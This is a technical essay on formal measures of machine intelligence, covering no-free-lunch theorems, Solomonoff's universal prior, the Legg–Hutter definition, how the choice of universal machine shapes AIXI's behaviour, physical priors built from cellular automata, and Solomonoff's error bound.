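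Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1, an agent that plans well and one that acts at random both score one half. The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state with a machine that is identical except that it gives 0 there. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it gets there at most once, so it can't use what it learns there.

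The ban on returning to a state matters a great deal because, without it, an agent can learn even when all environments count equally. For example, a machine might have a red and a blue button, each of which either always pays a dollar or never does. There are four such machines, all counted equally. An agent presses red first, then stays with red if it was paid and switches to blue if it wasn't. On average, it wins half the time in round one and three quarters of the time in round two. It improves because the buttons keep working the same way. If the machine moves to a new state after round one, the table has separate entries for round two, and the agent wins only half the time in that round too.

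Hibbard thought the ban was realistic because, by the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always under way somewhere, so the universe never returns to exactly the same state. That is true, but people don't predict from the state of the whole universe. Hibbard himself says they notice that something resembles what they have seen before.

Hibbard based his case for finite machines on Lloyd's calculation of how much computing the universe could have done. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd derived a maximum speed from the available energy and a maximum memory from the entropy that matter could have. He calculated that the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. Hibbard concluded that the universe is a finite-state machine with at most 2^(10⁹⁰) states, and that a measure of intelligence should also use finite-state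 machines.

The Legg–Hutter formula covers an infinite list of environments. With a finite list, complex environments can be given as much weight as simple ones, or more. Hibbard saw a case for giving them more, because an environment is a question for the agent and longer programs make harder questions. Hibbard kept both points in the short version published in 2009 and noted that the reviewers had discouraged them.

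Lloyd's figures give weaker support than Hibbard suggests. They cover only the region from which information could have reached us so far, and that region is growing. Lloyd also estimates that it could hold about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information. Even a finite list would only make equal weights possible, not sensible, and Hibbard's own theorem shows the problem with them.

Hibbard agreed that environments need weights that let agents predict the future from the past. He suggested writing the environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. Small changes in an action would then usually cause small changes in the result, as they do in our world. This amounts to a mild physical prior. He wrote that the key to a useful measure is how its weighting "abstracts from our world".

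### What Lattimore and Hutter proved

Lattimore and Hutter wanted a bias that works in every interesting domain, and proposed Solomonoff's prior. They call it universal because it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another. It disfavours problems with no structure, but nobody can learn those, just as nobody can learn to predict coin tosses.

Lattimore and Hutter first show that the prior gives some free lunch. Suppose a learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of items, and every label it sees is 1. The rule "everything is 1" has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed level however many items there are. The program for any rule with a few exceptions among the hidden items must specify where they are, so the rule's probability falls towards zero as the number of items grows. A learner that predicts 1 in this case, and does no worse than chance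 in the others, therefore beats chance on average. The margin may be tiny, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

The second result is more useful. It concerns a classifier that finds the simplest rule consistent with its training data and applies it to everything else. If a small, randomly chosen share of a large collection has labels, the classifier's error rate is at most roughly

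2 × (complexity of the true rule in bits) ÷ (number of labelled items)

For a million items with 100,000 labels, the bound is about 1% if the true rule is 500 bits long, leaving out some smaller terms. If the rule is 50,000 bits long, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The random choice of training data is essential. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first bit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule is then "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter thought that without good training data even the best algorithm would be unlikely to do well under Solomonoff's prior.

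An agent is often in the bad position because it sees the past and has to predict the future. Solomonoff's method suits that case better because it gets feedback after every prediction. It limits the total number of errors when the sequence is deterministic, but Lattimore and Hutter note that it gives no indication of when they will occur. The timing matters because an agent needs to be right when it meets a trap.

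Neither method is computable, though Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression software could approximate their classifier.

### As many priors on the other side

Both sides of this exchange so far treat the uniform prior as the problem. David Wolpert, who proved several of the original no-free-lunch theorems, thinks this misses the point of the theorems. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) replies to a book by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, but its argument applies equally to Lattimore and Hutter.

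Wolpert says that his theorems don't assume the uniform prior is true, or even reasonable. They also hold when one averages over all possible priors. Loosely speaking, there are as many priors under which method A beats method B as there are priors under which B beats A. So anyone who objects that the real world isn't uniform must also say how it isn't and defend that claim.

In the box example, swapping the probabilities of each pair of arrangements that differ only in box C turns the prior that favours 000 and 111 into one that favours 001 and 110. "C is unlike B" is now right two thirds of the time, and "C is like B" one third. Any prior, including Solomonoff's, has a counterpart with its predictions reversed in this way.

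Wolpert makes the same point about cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method did best on data held back from training. Scientists do something similar when they trust the theory that best predicted new experiments. Wolpert compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that did worst, and shows that under some priors anti-cross-validation does better than random guessing while cross-validation does worse.

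Few people would take such a prior seriously, and Wolpert doesn't ask them to. Counting priors doesn't show which one is right. Wolpert therefore doesn't refute Lattimore and Hutter, but he does show that their preference for simplicity is a substantive claim about the world that can't be derived from the mathematics.

Wolpert also uses physics to argue against a popular prior. Schurz favoured giving equal probability to every frequency, so that zero, one, two and three coins in the boxes are equally likely. That gives 1/4 to 000, 1/4 to 111 and 1/12 to each of the other arrangements, the same weights that made "C is like B" successful above. Wolpert replies that statistical physics instead gives equal probability to every arrangement, such as every pattern of a set of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and that thousands of experiments support this. Under this prior, two magnets pointing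 up are no evidence about a third. A prior that allows no learning is therefore sometimes the right one, and people learned from physics where it applies.

Wolpert also identifies some free lunches. The no-free-lunch theorems compare methods only by their average performance, so two methods can still differ when compared head to head. For example, one method could be 50 points ahead on one problem in six and 10 points behind on the other five, and their averages would be the same. Similarly, a forecaster who combines several experts according to their track records can limit how far she falls behind the best of them, whatever happens, but this doesn't help if none of the experts is any good. Wolpert adds that under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, such head-to-head advantages are no reason to prefer a method.

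### Evidence from data and neural networks

If a preference for simple programs is a claim about the world, we can look for evidence of it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued that real data are simple and that neural networks have a matching bias toward simplicity. Their experiments used models that are now old, but the paper is still a clear statement of the case.

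An ordinary compression program shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of speech recordings to 8.36 GB. When the data were randomly shuffled first, the compressed files were 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB. Keeping the original order therefore reduced the compressed size of the text by more than half, but that of the speech by only about 14%. Both datasets are still far too compressible to be random draws from all possible files.

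They also trained image-recognition networks on data unrelated to images, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each item in a record became one pixel. These networks are designed to use relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are meaningless here, but they still predicted well on records they hadn't seen. A theoretical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed explained most of their accuracy. This is good evidence for a bias that is useful outside the domain a network was built for, but it doesn't show that the generic bias is the best one available. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on why tree-based models, an older technique, still outperform deep learning on this kind of data.

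A test of language models used number sequences that short formulas can generate. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The largest version of GPT-3 had the strongest preference for sequences with short formulas.

GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues generated strings of 100 symbols with untrained versions of GPT-2. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

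| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest to largest | 60.81, 48.41, 46.34 |

With 100,000 strings from each source, the untrained networks' preference is statistically beyond doubt but very small, at less than half a percent. Nearly all of the simplicity in this test came from training on human text. That weakens the claim that the networks have the right assumption built in, though it fits the claim that the data are simple.

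Other work has found stronger effects in untrained networks. A network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes, and many different settings produce the same function. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises evidence that when researchers set the parameters at random, a function's probability of appearing falls exponentially with its complexity. Random guessing then has a fair chance of finding a simple target function but almost no chance of finding a complex one.

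Musat (2026) proved a more exact connection in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. Engineers usually train networks with a penalty on large parameters. For networks that run in a loop and store each parameter with fixed precision, Musat showed that the smallest total parameter size needed to compute a function approaches K ÷ log₂K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and the unit is the smallest step a parameter can take. A function whose shortest program is about a million bits long would need about 52,000 units. Minimizing total parameter size is therefore nearly the same as looking for the shortest program.

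The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not find. Musat also tested whether these looping networks reproduce the universal prior when their parameters are random, and the partial results were negative. In the limit of very large networks with independently drawn parameters, either almost none of the networks have small parameters or almost none ever produce output.

### Why simple rules should predict well

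Even if networks prefer simple functions, we still need to explain why that preference helps. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that this explanation is missing.

Classical learning theory has a theorem that resembles Occam's razor. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits. A program that is wrong in at least 10% of cases has less than two chances in 100 trillion of getting 300 randomly drawn examples right. The chance that any such program among the two million does so is about 4 in 100 million. A learner that considers only these programs is therefore very unlikely to be misled by an inaccurate one that fits all the examples.

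The calculation doesn't depend on the programs being short. It would give the same result for any two million rules, however complicated, as long as someone fixed the list in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues say the theorem is about the simplicity of the class of rules, not of the individual rules in it.

Neural networks choose from a very large set of functions. In a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others, networks learned random labels for images almost perfectly, which shows that they can fit practically anything. The same kinds of network predicted well when the labels were real. Many researchers conclude that, among all the functions that fit, networks pick simple ones, and that simple ones are more likely to be right. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that establishes the second claim. Some bounds, such as Lattimore and Hutter's, favor simpler rules, but they guarantee low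 error only if a simple rule fits the data, which depends on the problem.

They consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to say that the world is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is to say that the people who collect and organise data may make choices that produce datasets with simple patterns. A third is to give up on a general answer and defend the assumption separately in each domain.

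The classical theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption that nature is uniform. It is close to the first feature on Taylor's list, that the laws are the same at all places and times. A learner with a short list of rules, one of which fits, doesn't need to assume that the world is simple, but it still needs to assume that old and new cases share a source.

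### Does the assumption have to be physics?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some assumption, but not which one, so they don't favour physics over simplicity. A prior that assumes constant laws and local causes also has a mirror image, under which its users would do worse than chance.

A preference for simple programs even provides part of what Taylor wanted from physics. A program in which the sky turns green on a particular day has to specify the day. If that takes 20 extra bits, the universal prior makes the change about a million times less probable than the sky staying blue. The exact number of bits depends on the universal machine, but an agent with this prior expects laws to stay the same without having that assumption built in.

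But it doesn't give Kosoy what she was looking for. Lattimore and Hutter's results are about classification, where a guess doesn't affect what the learner sees next, and they remark that problems where actions affect later observations are more complex. The two-button panel is one such problem. Its two worlds can have equally short programs, so a preference for short programs gives the agent no reason to press one button rather than the other. Assuming our physics would help only if the agent could use it to infer something about the buttons from what it observes of the panel.

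The experiments can't decide between the two assumptions either, because almost all the data come from one universe. If real datasets are simple, the physics of our universe may be the reason. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports that Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick suggested this in 2017. In their view, neural networks generalise because the problems people care about usually come from systems whose energy follows a simple polynomial formula, which is a general property of our universe. The 2025 paper questions whether this is the same kind of simplicity as having a short symbolic description.

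Tests on artificial strings may not avoid the problem, even though repeated symbols have no physics in them. A string made of repeated blocks looks the same after a shift of one block, so a network's preference for such strings could be described as a preference for short programs or as an assumption that the same rule holds at every position.

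## How the choice of universal machine brings in assumptions about the world

The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it, so a preference for short programs is incomplete until someone chooses a machine, and that choice can carry assumptions about the world. Defenders of the universal prior can cite the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice matters, but the theorem still allows a difference in program length large enough to encode a complete description of our physics.

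### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V, some string of bits, called an emulator, makes U behave exactly like V from then on. Suppose the shortest emulator of V on U is 500 bits long. U can then produce any object by reading the emulator followed by the object's shortest program on V, so the object's complexity on U is at most 500 bits more than its complexity on V.

The same argument works in the other direction with a different emulator, which might be 700 bits long. So the two machines never disagree about the complexity of any object by more than 700 bits. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the general statement:

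K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x)

Here K_U(x) is the complexity of object x on machine U, and K_U(V) is the length of the shortest emulator of V on U. The emulator's length doesn't depend on x.

A difference of 700 bits is less than a tenth of a percent of the length of an object's shortest program if that program has a million bits, but 35 times its length if it has 20. Müller points out that AI and physics often deal with short strings, so the constant can matter a great deal in those fields.

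### A machine with our physics built in

Suppose the shortest simulator of our physics takes 10,000 bits on some plain machine. An engineer can build a different universal machine by wiring this simulator into the plain one. The new machine runs the simulator if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as a program on the plain machine.

The new machine can run any program the plain one can, if one bit is added to it. But our physics now has a one-bit program, so its weight under the universal prior rises from 2^(−10,000) to 2^(−1), a factor of 2^9,999. A program that doesn't use the simulator loses half its weight. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because an emulator of the new machine on the plain one must contain the simulator, which makes it about 10,000 bits long.

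Müller uses the same construction with a string of a million coin tosses. The string has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine, but more than one half on a machine with the string built in. He writes that the second machine is obviously unnatural, but the theory treats all universal machines alike and has no criterion for calling any of them unnatural.

A prior that favours worlds like ours therefore needs no change to the Legg–Hutter formula. In the earlier example, agent B overtook agent A once the world with our physics had about 57 times its original weight. Choosing a universal machine on which that world's program is six bits shorter multiplies its weight by 64, which is enough for B to overtake A.

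### A machine that makes AIXI obey any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. An unlucky choice of machine can make it follow almost any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They build the prior like this:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior and the mixture of environments it defines.
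2. Add an environment that behaves exactly like that mixture for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to hell, where the reward is zero forever.
3. Divide the weight between the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε (epsilon), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the punishing environment gets about 99% and the mixture 1%.

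This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. If the agent disobeys, it is 99% sure of getting nothing from then on, and in the remaining 1% it can't get more than the maximum reward of 1, so disobeying is worth less than 0.01. If it obeys, it expects whatever the policy would ordinarily earn, so obeying is better whenever that is more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

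Kosoy's left-arm agent was afraid of one action. This one is afraid of every action except the one its policy prescribes.

The machine behind such a prior can be quite close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits on the bad machine when ε is 0.01. An emulator of the bad machine on the ordinary one has to describe the policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. A few bits in the right place are therefore enough to stop AIXI from acting, whereas the physics machine needed a 10,000-bit head start to change an agent's beliefs drastically.

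A dogmatic prior can do worse damage than paralysis. If AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward for each correct prediction, some dogmatic priors can make it stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that makes AIXI indifferent to what it does. Every program on this machine begins with a random key that has one bit for each step of the agent's life, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions at that step. All keys are equally likely, so every policy has the same expected reward. This example is easier to dismiss because it works only for a fixed lifetime, and for an agent that lives for a million steps, every program must be at least a million bits long.

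### Intelligence scores that depend on the machine

These priors also affect the Legg–Hutter score. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same universal machine as the person scoring it. On another machine, it can score almost as low as any agent can. This happens when the machine gives AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow a computable policy with a very low score.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the universal machine used to score it. Suppose AIXI's first move is to press button A. A scoring machine can put 99% of the weight on an environment where pressing A first gives zero reward forever and any other first move gives maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Under some other machine, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter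 intelligence is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Hibbard had already noted that the choice of machine can affect agents' relative intelligence.

Nobody would use these contrived machines to score real systems, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural. Their theorems do not settle whether dogs, flies and chatbots would rank in the same order on all machines that people would consider reasonable. But a defender who wants to exclude the unreasonable machines needs a rule for identifying them.

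Whichever universal prior it uses, AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if all computable environments count.

Whether one player does at least as well as another everywhere depends on which environments are included. Suppose a machine has a red and a blue button, and only one of them pays $1 per press. Over 20 presses, a sensible player who starts with red and switches if it doesn't pay earns $20 or $19, while a player who alternates earns $10 whichever button pays. If the two versions of this machine are the only environments, the alternating player isn't Pareto optimal, because the sensible player earns more in both. Now add a third machine that pays $1 for a first press of red. If the next press is blue, it pays for that press and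 every later one, but if the next press is red, it never pays again. The alternating player earns $20 on this machine and the sensible player earns $1, so the sensible player no longer does at least as well in every environment.

For any policy and any challenger, one can find the first point where the two act differently and write a similar environment that rewards the policy for its choice. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Each needs only a finite number of states, so limiting the complexity of environments doesn't remove them. An assumption that excludes them could make Pareto optimality meaningful again, as it was with the two original machines.

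### Why more data helps prediction but may not help action

A predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior can recover from a bad choice of machine. If a sequence follows a deterministic computable rule, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the rule's complexity. Changing the machine changes that complexity by at most a constant, so it adds only a limited number of mistakes.

Suppose that, on the plain machine, we compare the 10,000-bit physics simulator with a 100-bit rule. The simulator predicts every observed bit with certainty, while the rule gives each bit even odds. The simulator's initial weight is smaller by a factor of 2^9,900, but each observed bit doubles its odds relative to the rule, so the two have equal weight after 9,900 bits. On the machine with physics built in, the simulator has more weight from the start. After enough data, predictors based on the two machines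 make nearly the same predictions.

An agent with the dogmatic prior never corrects it. While the agent obeys its policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so after a billion steps their probabilities are still 99% and 1%. The agent could find out which is true only by disobeying, and its prior leads it to expect punishment if it does. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the actions it takes. But it need not learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

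An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception. It learns to predict bit sequences well because a threat about the distant future can't deter it. The problem also disappears in a class of worlds where the agent sees the full state and can always return to any state, if it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. The assumption that the agent can always return resembles Kosoy's suggestion that our world is effectively reversible. If mistakes are never permanent, the class should exclude hypotheses about eternal punishment.

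Another remedy is to make the agent explore on purpose. Lattimore designed such an agent, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. But this means only the best possible from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that presses the wrong one of Kosoy's two buttons and lands in hell still meets this standard, because it can do no better there. Leike and Hutter add that Lattimore's agent has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Forced exploration thus removes the influence of the machine by giving up the caution that an agent needs around traps.

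### Looking for a natural machine

If one universal machine were clearly more natural than the rest, most of these problems would go away. One proposal is to accept only machines that have a short emulator on a standard reference machine and can emulate that machine with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. The rule would also have to be strict, since the dogmatic machine for a simple policy is only a few bits away from an ordinary one.

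Müller tried to do without a reference machine by rating each machine on how easily the others can emulate it. The physics machine can emulate the plain one after a single bit, while the plain one needs about 10,000 bits to emulate the physics machine. He hoped that unnatural machines would be hard to emulate in general.

To make this precise, he considered a random walk among universal machines. A machine reads a random bit and from then on acts as some other machine, just as the physics machine acts as the plain one after a 1. After another random bit, it may change again. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine is. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

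The walk doesn't settle into a stable distribution over machines. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines, each of which is very likely to turn into the next. The probability of moving along the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities shows that a walk that starts on the chain has at least about a 29% chance of following it forever. The long-run share of every machine is then zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

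He could make the walk settle by allowing only some machines, for example those that return to a particular machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. But someone then has to choose the string and the machine.

Müller also gave a more general reason for the failure. Suppose we want the complexity of the exact state of a box of gas. We could list the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the velocities first. A program can translate either description into the other, but the two strings may have different complexities. In effect, the two encodings give different names to the same states. Renaming the outputs of every machine leaves the emulation relations between them unchanged, so no measure based on those relations can be used to single out one set of names. He concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

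The theorems cover his own construction, and the extension to all other attempts is by analogy. The analogy is a good argument against any criterion that treats all encodings alike. But a criterion that uses something other than the mathematics of programs, such as physics, could still prefer one encoding.

### Measuring programs by volume, energy or action

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. A device's prior probability is proportional to e^(−λV), where V is its volume and λ (lambda) sets how fast the probability falls as volume increases. With λ at 1, each extra unit of volume divides a device's prior probability by about 2.7.

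He also suggests using the device's energy or its action, a physical quantity with units of energy multiplied by time. Other versions also count the resources needed to build the device or send the message.

Taking physical size into account would deal with universal machines that contain arbitrary information. A machine with the results of a million coin tosses wired into it has to store them, so it takes up more space than one without them. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen had objected that the computable functions can be listed in any bizarre order. Özkural makes the same reply to him, that a substantial reordering needs extra hardware and an infinite random one wouldn't fit in the observable universe.

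Özkural acknowledges that his definition is too abstract to use until someone connects it to physical law. He adds that science has no complete description of how the universe computes at the lowest level, and that a language at that level would be hopeless for most everyday problems. He would therefore give the learner a memory bank of prior knowledge about its field. Özkural reports that Solomonoff had also found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

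Volume and energy are both objective measures, but they can rank the same two messages differently, because a small device might use a lot of energy and a large one very little. Özkural gives no decisive reason to prefer one measure, and he leaves λ open too.

This proposal avoids Müller's problem by assuming our physics. A world with different laws then counts as complex if it is hard to simulate with matter in our universe. Someone who wants a scale of intelligence that is the same in any universe can't accept that, but it would suit someone who thinks only our universe matters.

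### Janzing's physical prior

In *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, Janzing (2010) built a prior from a toy universe instead of the real one. He had two objections to Solomonoff's prior.

His first example was lightning. The number 0 has a shorter program than 24.35219, so Solomonoff's prior assigns a higher probability to the next lightning strike being at longitude 0° than at 24.35219°. If the longer number takes 23 extra bits, the ratio is about eight million to one. But the length of a longitude's description has no effect on where lightning strikes. Zero longitude runs through Greenwich by convention, and if geographers had chosen Paris, the prior would favour Paris instead, which is Müller's renaming problem applied to a map.

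For prediction, the error should be mostly temporary. The universal prior also includes short programs that give every longitude the same probability, and after some strikes at scattered places, these programs will have most of the weight in its predictions. Still, a prior with the symmetries of physical law built in would treat all longitudes equally from the start.

Janzing also objected that Solomonoff's prior ignores how fragile a computation is. Under this prior, a short program counts as a probable cause even if it runs for a billion years and a single disturbance would ruin the result. But real processes are never completely isolated from their surroundings, which can disturb them.

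Janzing's alternative uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have a few possible states. At every step, each cell changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours, and the rule is the same for all cells at all times. This builds in the assumptions that laws are constant and causes are local. He also requires the rule to be reversible, so that the present state of the grid determines its past.

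If every cell started in a random state, a reversible rule would keep the whole grid random and no pattern would be favoured. Janzing therefore makes one half of the grid random and sets the other half to zero. The random half is like a hot region and the zero half like a cold one, and interesting structure can grow at the boundary between them, just as life depends on differences in temperature. The prior probability of a pattern at a given time is the probability that this starting state produces it by then.

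The random half serves as a randomly typed program, and the empty half as blank memory. Suppose a pattern appears whenever 20 cells in the random half, each with two possible states, start out correctly. Its probability is then at least one in 2^20, or about one in a million. As in Solomonoff's prior, each further cell that must start correctly halves this figure. But Janzing counts every cell whose state matters, including those that only need to be blank. If a process in the random half works only when 1,000 cells around it are blank, those cells reduce the probability by a factor of 2^1,000, however short the program is.

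The prior has fewer symmetries than the law it comes from. Moving a pattern along the boundary doesn't change its probability, but moving it away from the boundary may, because an empty patch is harder to make deep inside the random half. The probabilities also change with time. Janzing suggests averaging over all times, giving more weight to those with lower Kolmogorov complexity. That would bring back an ordinary universal machine and its arbitrary choices, although in a smaller role.

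### Do suitable automata exist?

Janzing wanted his toy universe to be physically universal, meaning that any change to any finite region can be made by setting up the cells around it in the right way and waiting. An automaton can run every program and still lack this property. In Conway's Game of Life, a well-known automaton, a lone live cell vanishes without a trace, so no machinery outside its region could ever detect that it had been there. Other automata allow impenetrable walls. Janzing didn't know whether any automaton had the property.

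Schaeffer (2014) constructed one in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. Its cells are either full or empty, and the full ones behave like particles that move diagonally across a two-dimensional grid. The particles pass through each other unless exactly three meet in a block of four cells. The rule is reversible, conserves the number of particles, and stays the same when the grid is rotated or reflected.

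Schaeffer's proof relies on all the particles eventually leaving any region. Other particles, placed outside in advance, intercept the departing ones and carry their information to a kind of circuit, which computes the desired result. The circuit then sends particles back so that they arrive together and form the new pattern. Schaeffer estimates that a simple change to a region of 10 by 10 cells would take about 50,000 steps.

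Salo and Törmä (2015) then did the same in one dimension in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, and Schaeffer (2015) gave a quantum version in *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton*. *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (2020) proves that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can also be physically universal.

So the kind of universe Janzing wanted exists mathematically. That doesn't settle whether his prior is universal, because he left open whether it gives every pattern some probability. The definition of physical universality allows someone to prepare the cells on all sides of a region, while Janzing's random programs occupy only half of the grid.

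It isn't clear either that such a universe would suit intelligence. Aaronson, in a blog post also called *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, explains that any finite set of particles in Schaeffer's automaton ends up as four clouds that drift apart forever, so a finite machine can't compute indefinitely. He calls the construction wildly sensitive to noise.

*Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (Janzing and Wocjan, 2017) describes a related drawback. If a region's surroundings can control it completely, they can also disturb it, so no memory in such a world is perfectly safe. In Schaeffer's automaton, the number of cells someone must prepare grows in proportion to the number of operations. Machinery that runs for a long time should therefore be extremely rare in random surroundings. Whether this holds in all physically universal automata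 is an open question.

### A universal prior with a bias towards our world

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, see the dependence on the choice of machine as an advantage. They write of their ideal agent that "we do want it to be universal, but biased towards our world". They would build prior knowledge into the machine so that useful programs are short and the agent needs less data. They warn that without this bias, even an agent with unlimited computing power might learn about the world too slowly to survive.

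Such an agent can still learn any computable rule, because every program keeps some weight. The choice of machine also can't reverse the preference for simplicity. There are only finitely many short programs, so on any machine most worlds must have long ones.

A small bias can change what an agent does. Kosoy's left-arm agent gave the dangerous world a probability of 2%, and it would have lifted its arm if that probability had been below about 1.1%. If a different machine makes the program for the harmless world one bit shorter, the probability of danger falls to 1.01% and the agent lifts its arm. If our physics implies that lifting an arm is harmless, a machine with physics built in could correct many such overestimates of danger at once. Potapov and Rodionov also expected the influence of the machine to fade with enough data, but Leike and Hutter's later result shows that this may not happen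 when the agent avoids collecting the data because it considers doing so too dangerous.

### What is left of the dispute

A prior that gives 90% of its weight to worlds with our physics and 10% to an ordinary universal mixture is itself a universal prior, so someone can hold both views. This weakens the claim that the universal prior cannot take physics into account, and also Legg and Hutter's claim to a single scale free of assumptions about our world. Two laboratories using different universal machines could rank the same agents differently, and to agree on a machine they would have to agree on which worlds should count as simple.

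The disagreement is greater for definitions that admit only worlds with our physics. No universal machine can produce such a definition, because the definition gives all other worlds zero weight. Evidence can raise the probability a predictor assigns to other laws if that probability starts at 10%, but not if it starts at zero.

The biased machine also doesn't give Kosoy the explanation she wanted. If people choose the machine after learning what our world is like, it is no surprise that an agent built on it does well here.

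The choice of machine also does little to reduce computing time. Potapov and Rodionov point out that no universal machine removes the need for an exhaustive search through programs. They propose splitting the agent's experience into parts, such as separate images, and describing what the parts have in common only once. If the remaining description is a 200-bit program, a search may have to go through 2^200 candidates, or more than 10^60. If it splits into ten independent 20-bit programs, about ten million candidates are enough. But this works only if the parts of the world are nearly independent of each other, which a short program for the whole world doesn't guarantee.

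## What it costs to learn physics from the universal prior

An engineer can give an agent a head start by building physics into its universal machine, but defenders of the Legg–Hutter definition can reply that the agent doesn't need one. If our physics is computable and has a reasonably short program, the universal prior already gives it some weight, and an agent with that prior will learn it from experience. A definition of intelligence can then leave physics out. Müller (2017) observed in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* that wherever physics gives a probability for the next observation, Solomonoff's method will give nearly the same one after enough observations.

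This is the best reply the universalists have, and a theorem of Solomonoff's puts a number on "enough".

### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose bits arrive one at a time from a source that a program of k bits can describe. At each step the source has some probability of producing a 1, and a predictor that doesn't know the source gives its own probability. Square the difference between the two probabilities at every step and add up the squares. If the predictor uses the universal prior, then on average, and however long the sequence is,

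total squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × k ≈ 0.35 × k

The proof has four steps.

1. The predictor is a mixture of all computable sources, and the true source has a weight of 2^(−k) in it. Whatever bits arrive, the mixture therefore gives them at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the true source gives them.
2. In an efficient code, each halving of a sequence's probability costs one more bit. Someone who records the data with the mixture's probabilities therefore needs at most k bits more than someone who uses the true ones.
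3. On average, those extra bits are the sum of the KL divergences between the true probabilities and the predictor's at each step.
4. When the predictor's probability is off by d, the KL divergence at that step is at least 2d²/ln 2, or about 2.9 × d² bits. (For a fair coin and a prediction of 60%, this gives 0.029 bits, and the exact figure is 0.0294.) Since the total is at most k bits, the squared errors can't add up to more than k × (ln 2)/2.

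Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the same bound with an added constant, which depends on the universal machine just as the constant in the invariance theorem does. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's theorem the key result that justifies using his method on long sequences of low complexity.

For a source described by a 10,000-bit program, the bound on total squared error is about 3,466. A predictor that assigns a probability of 50% when the true probability is 100% has a squared error of 0.25, so it can make this error on at most about 13,900 bits. It can be off by one percentage point on at most about 35 million bits, which is 35 seconds of video at a million bits per second. By this measure, learning physics takes very little data.

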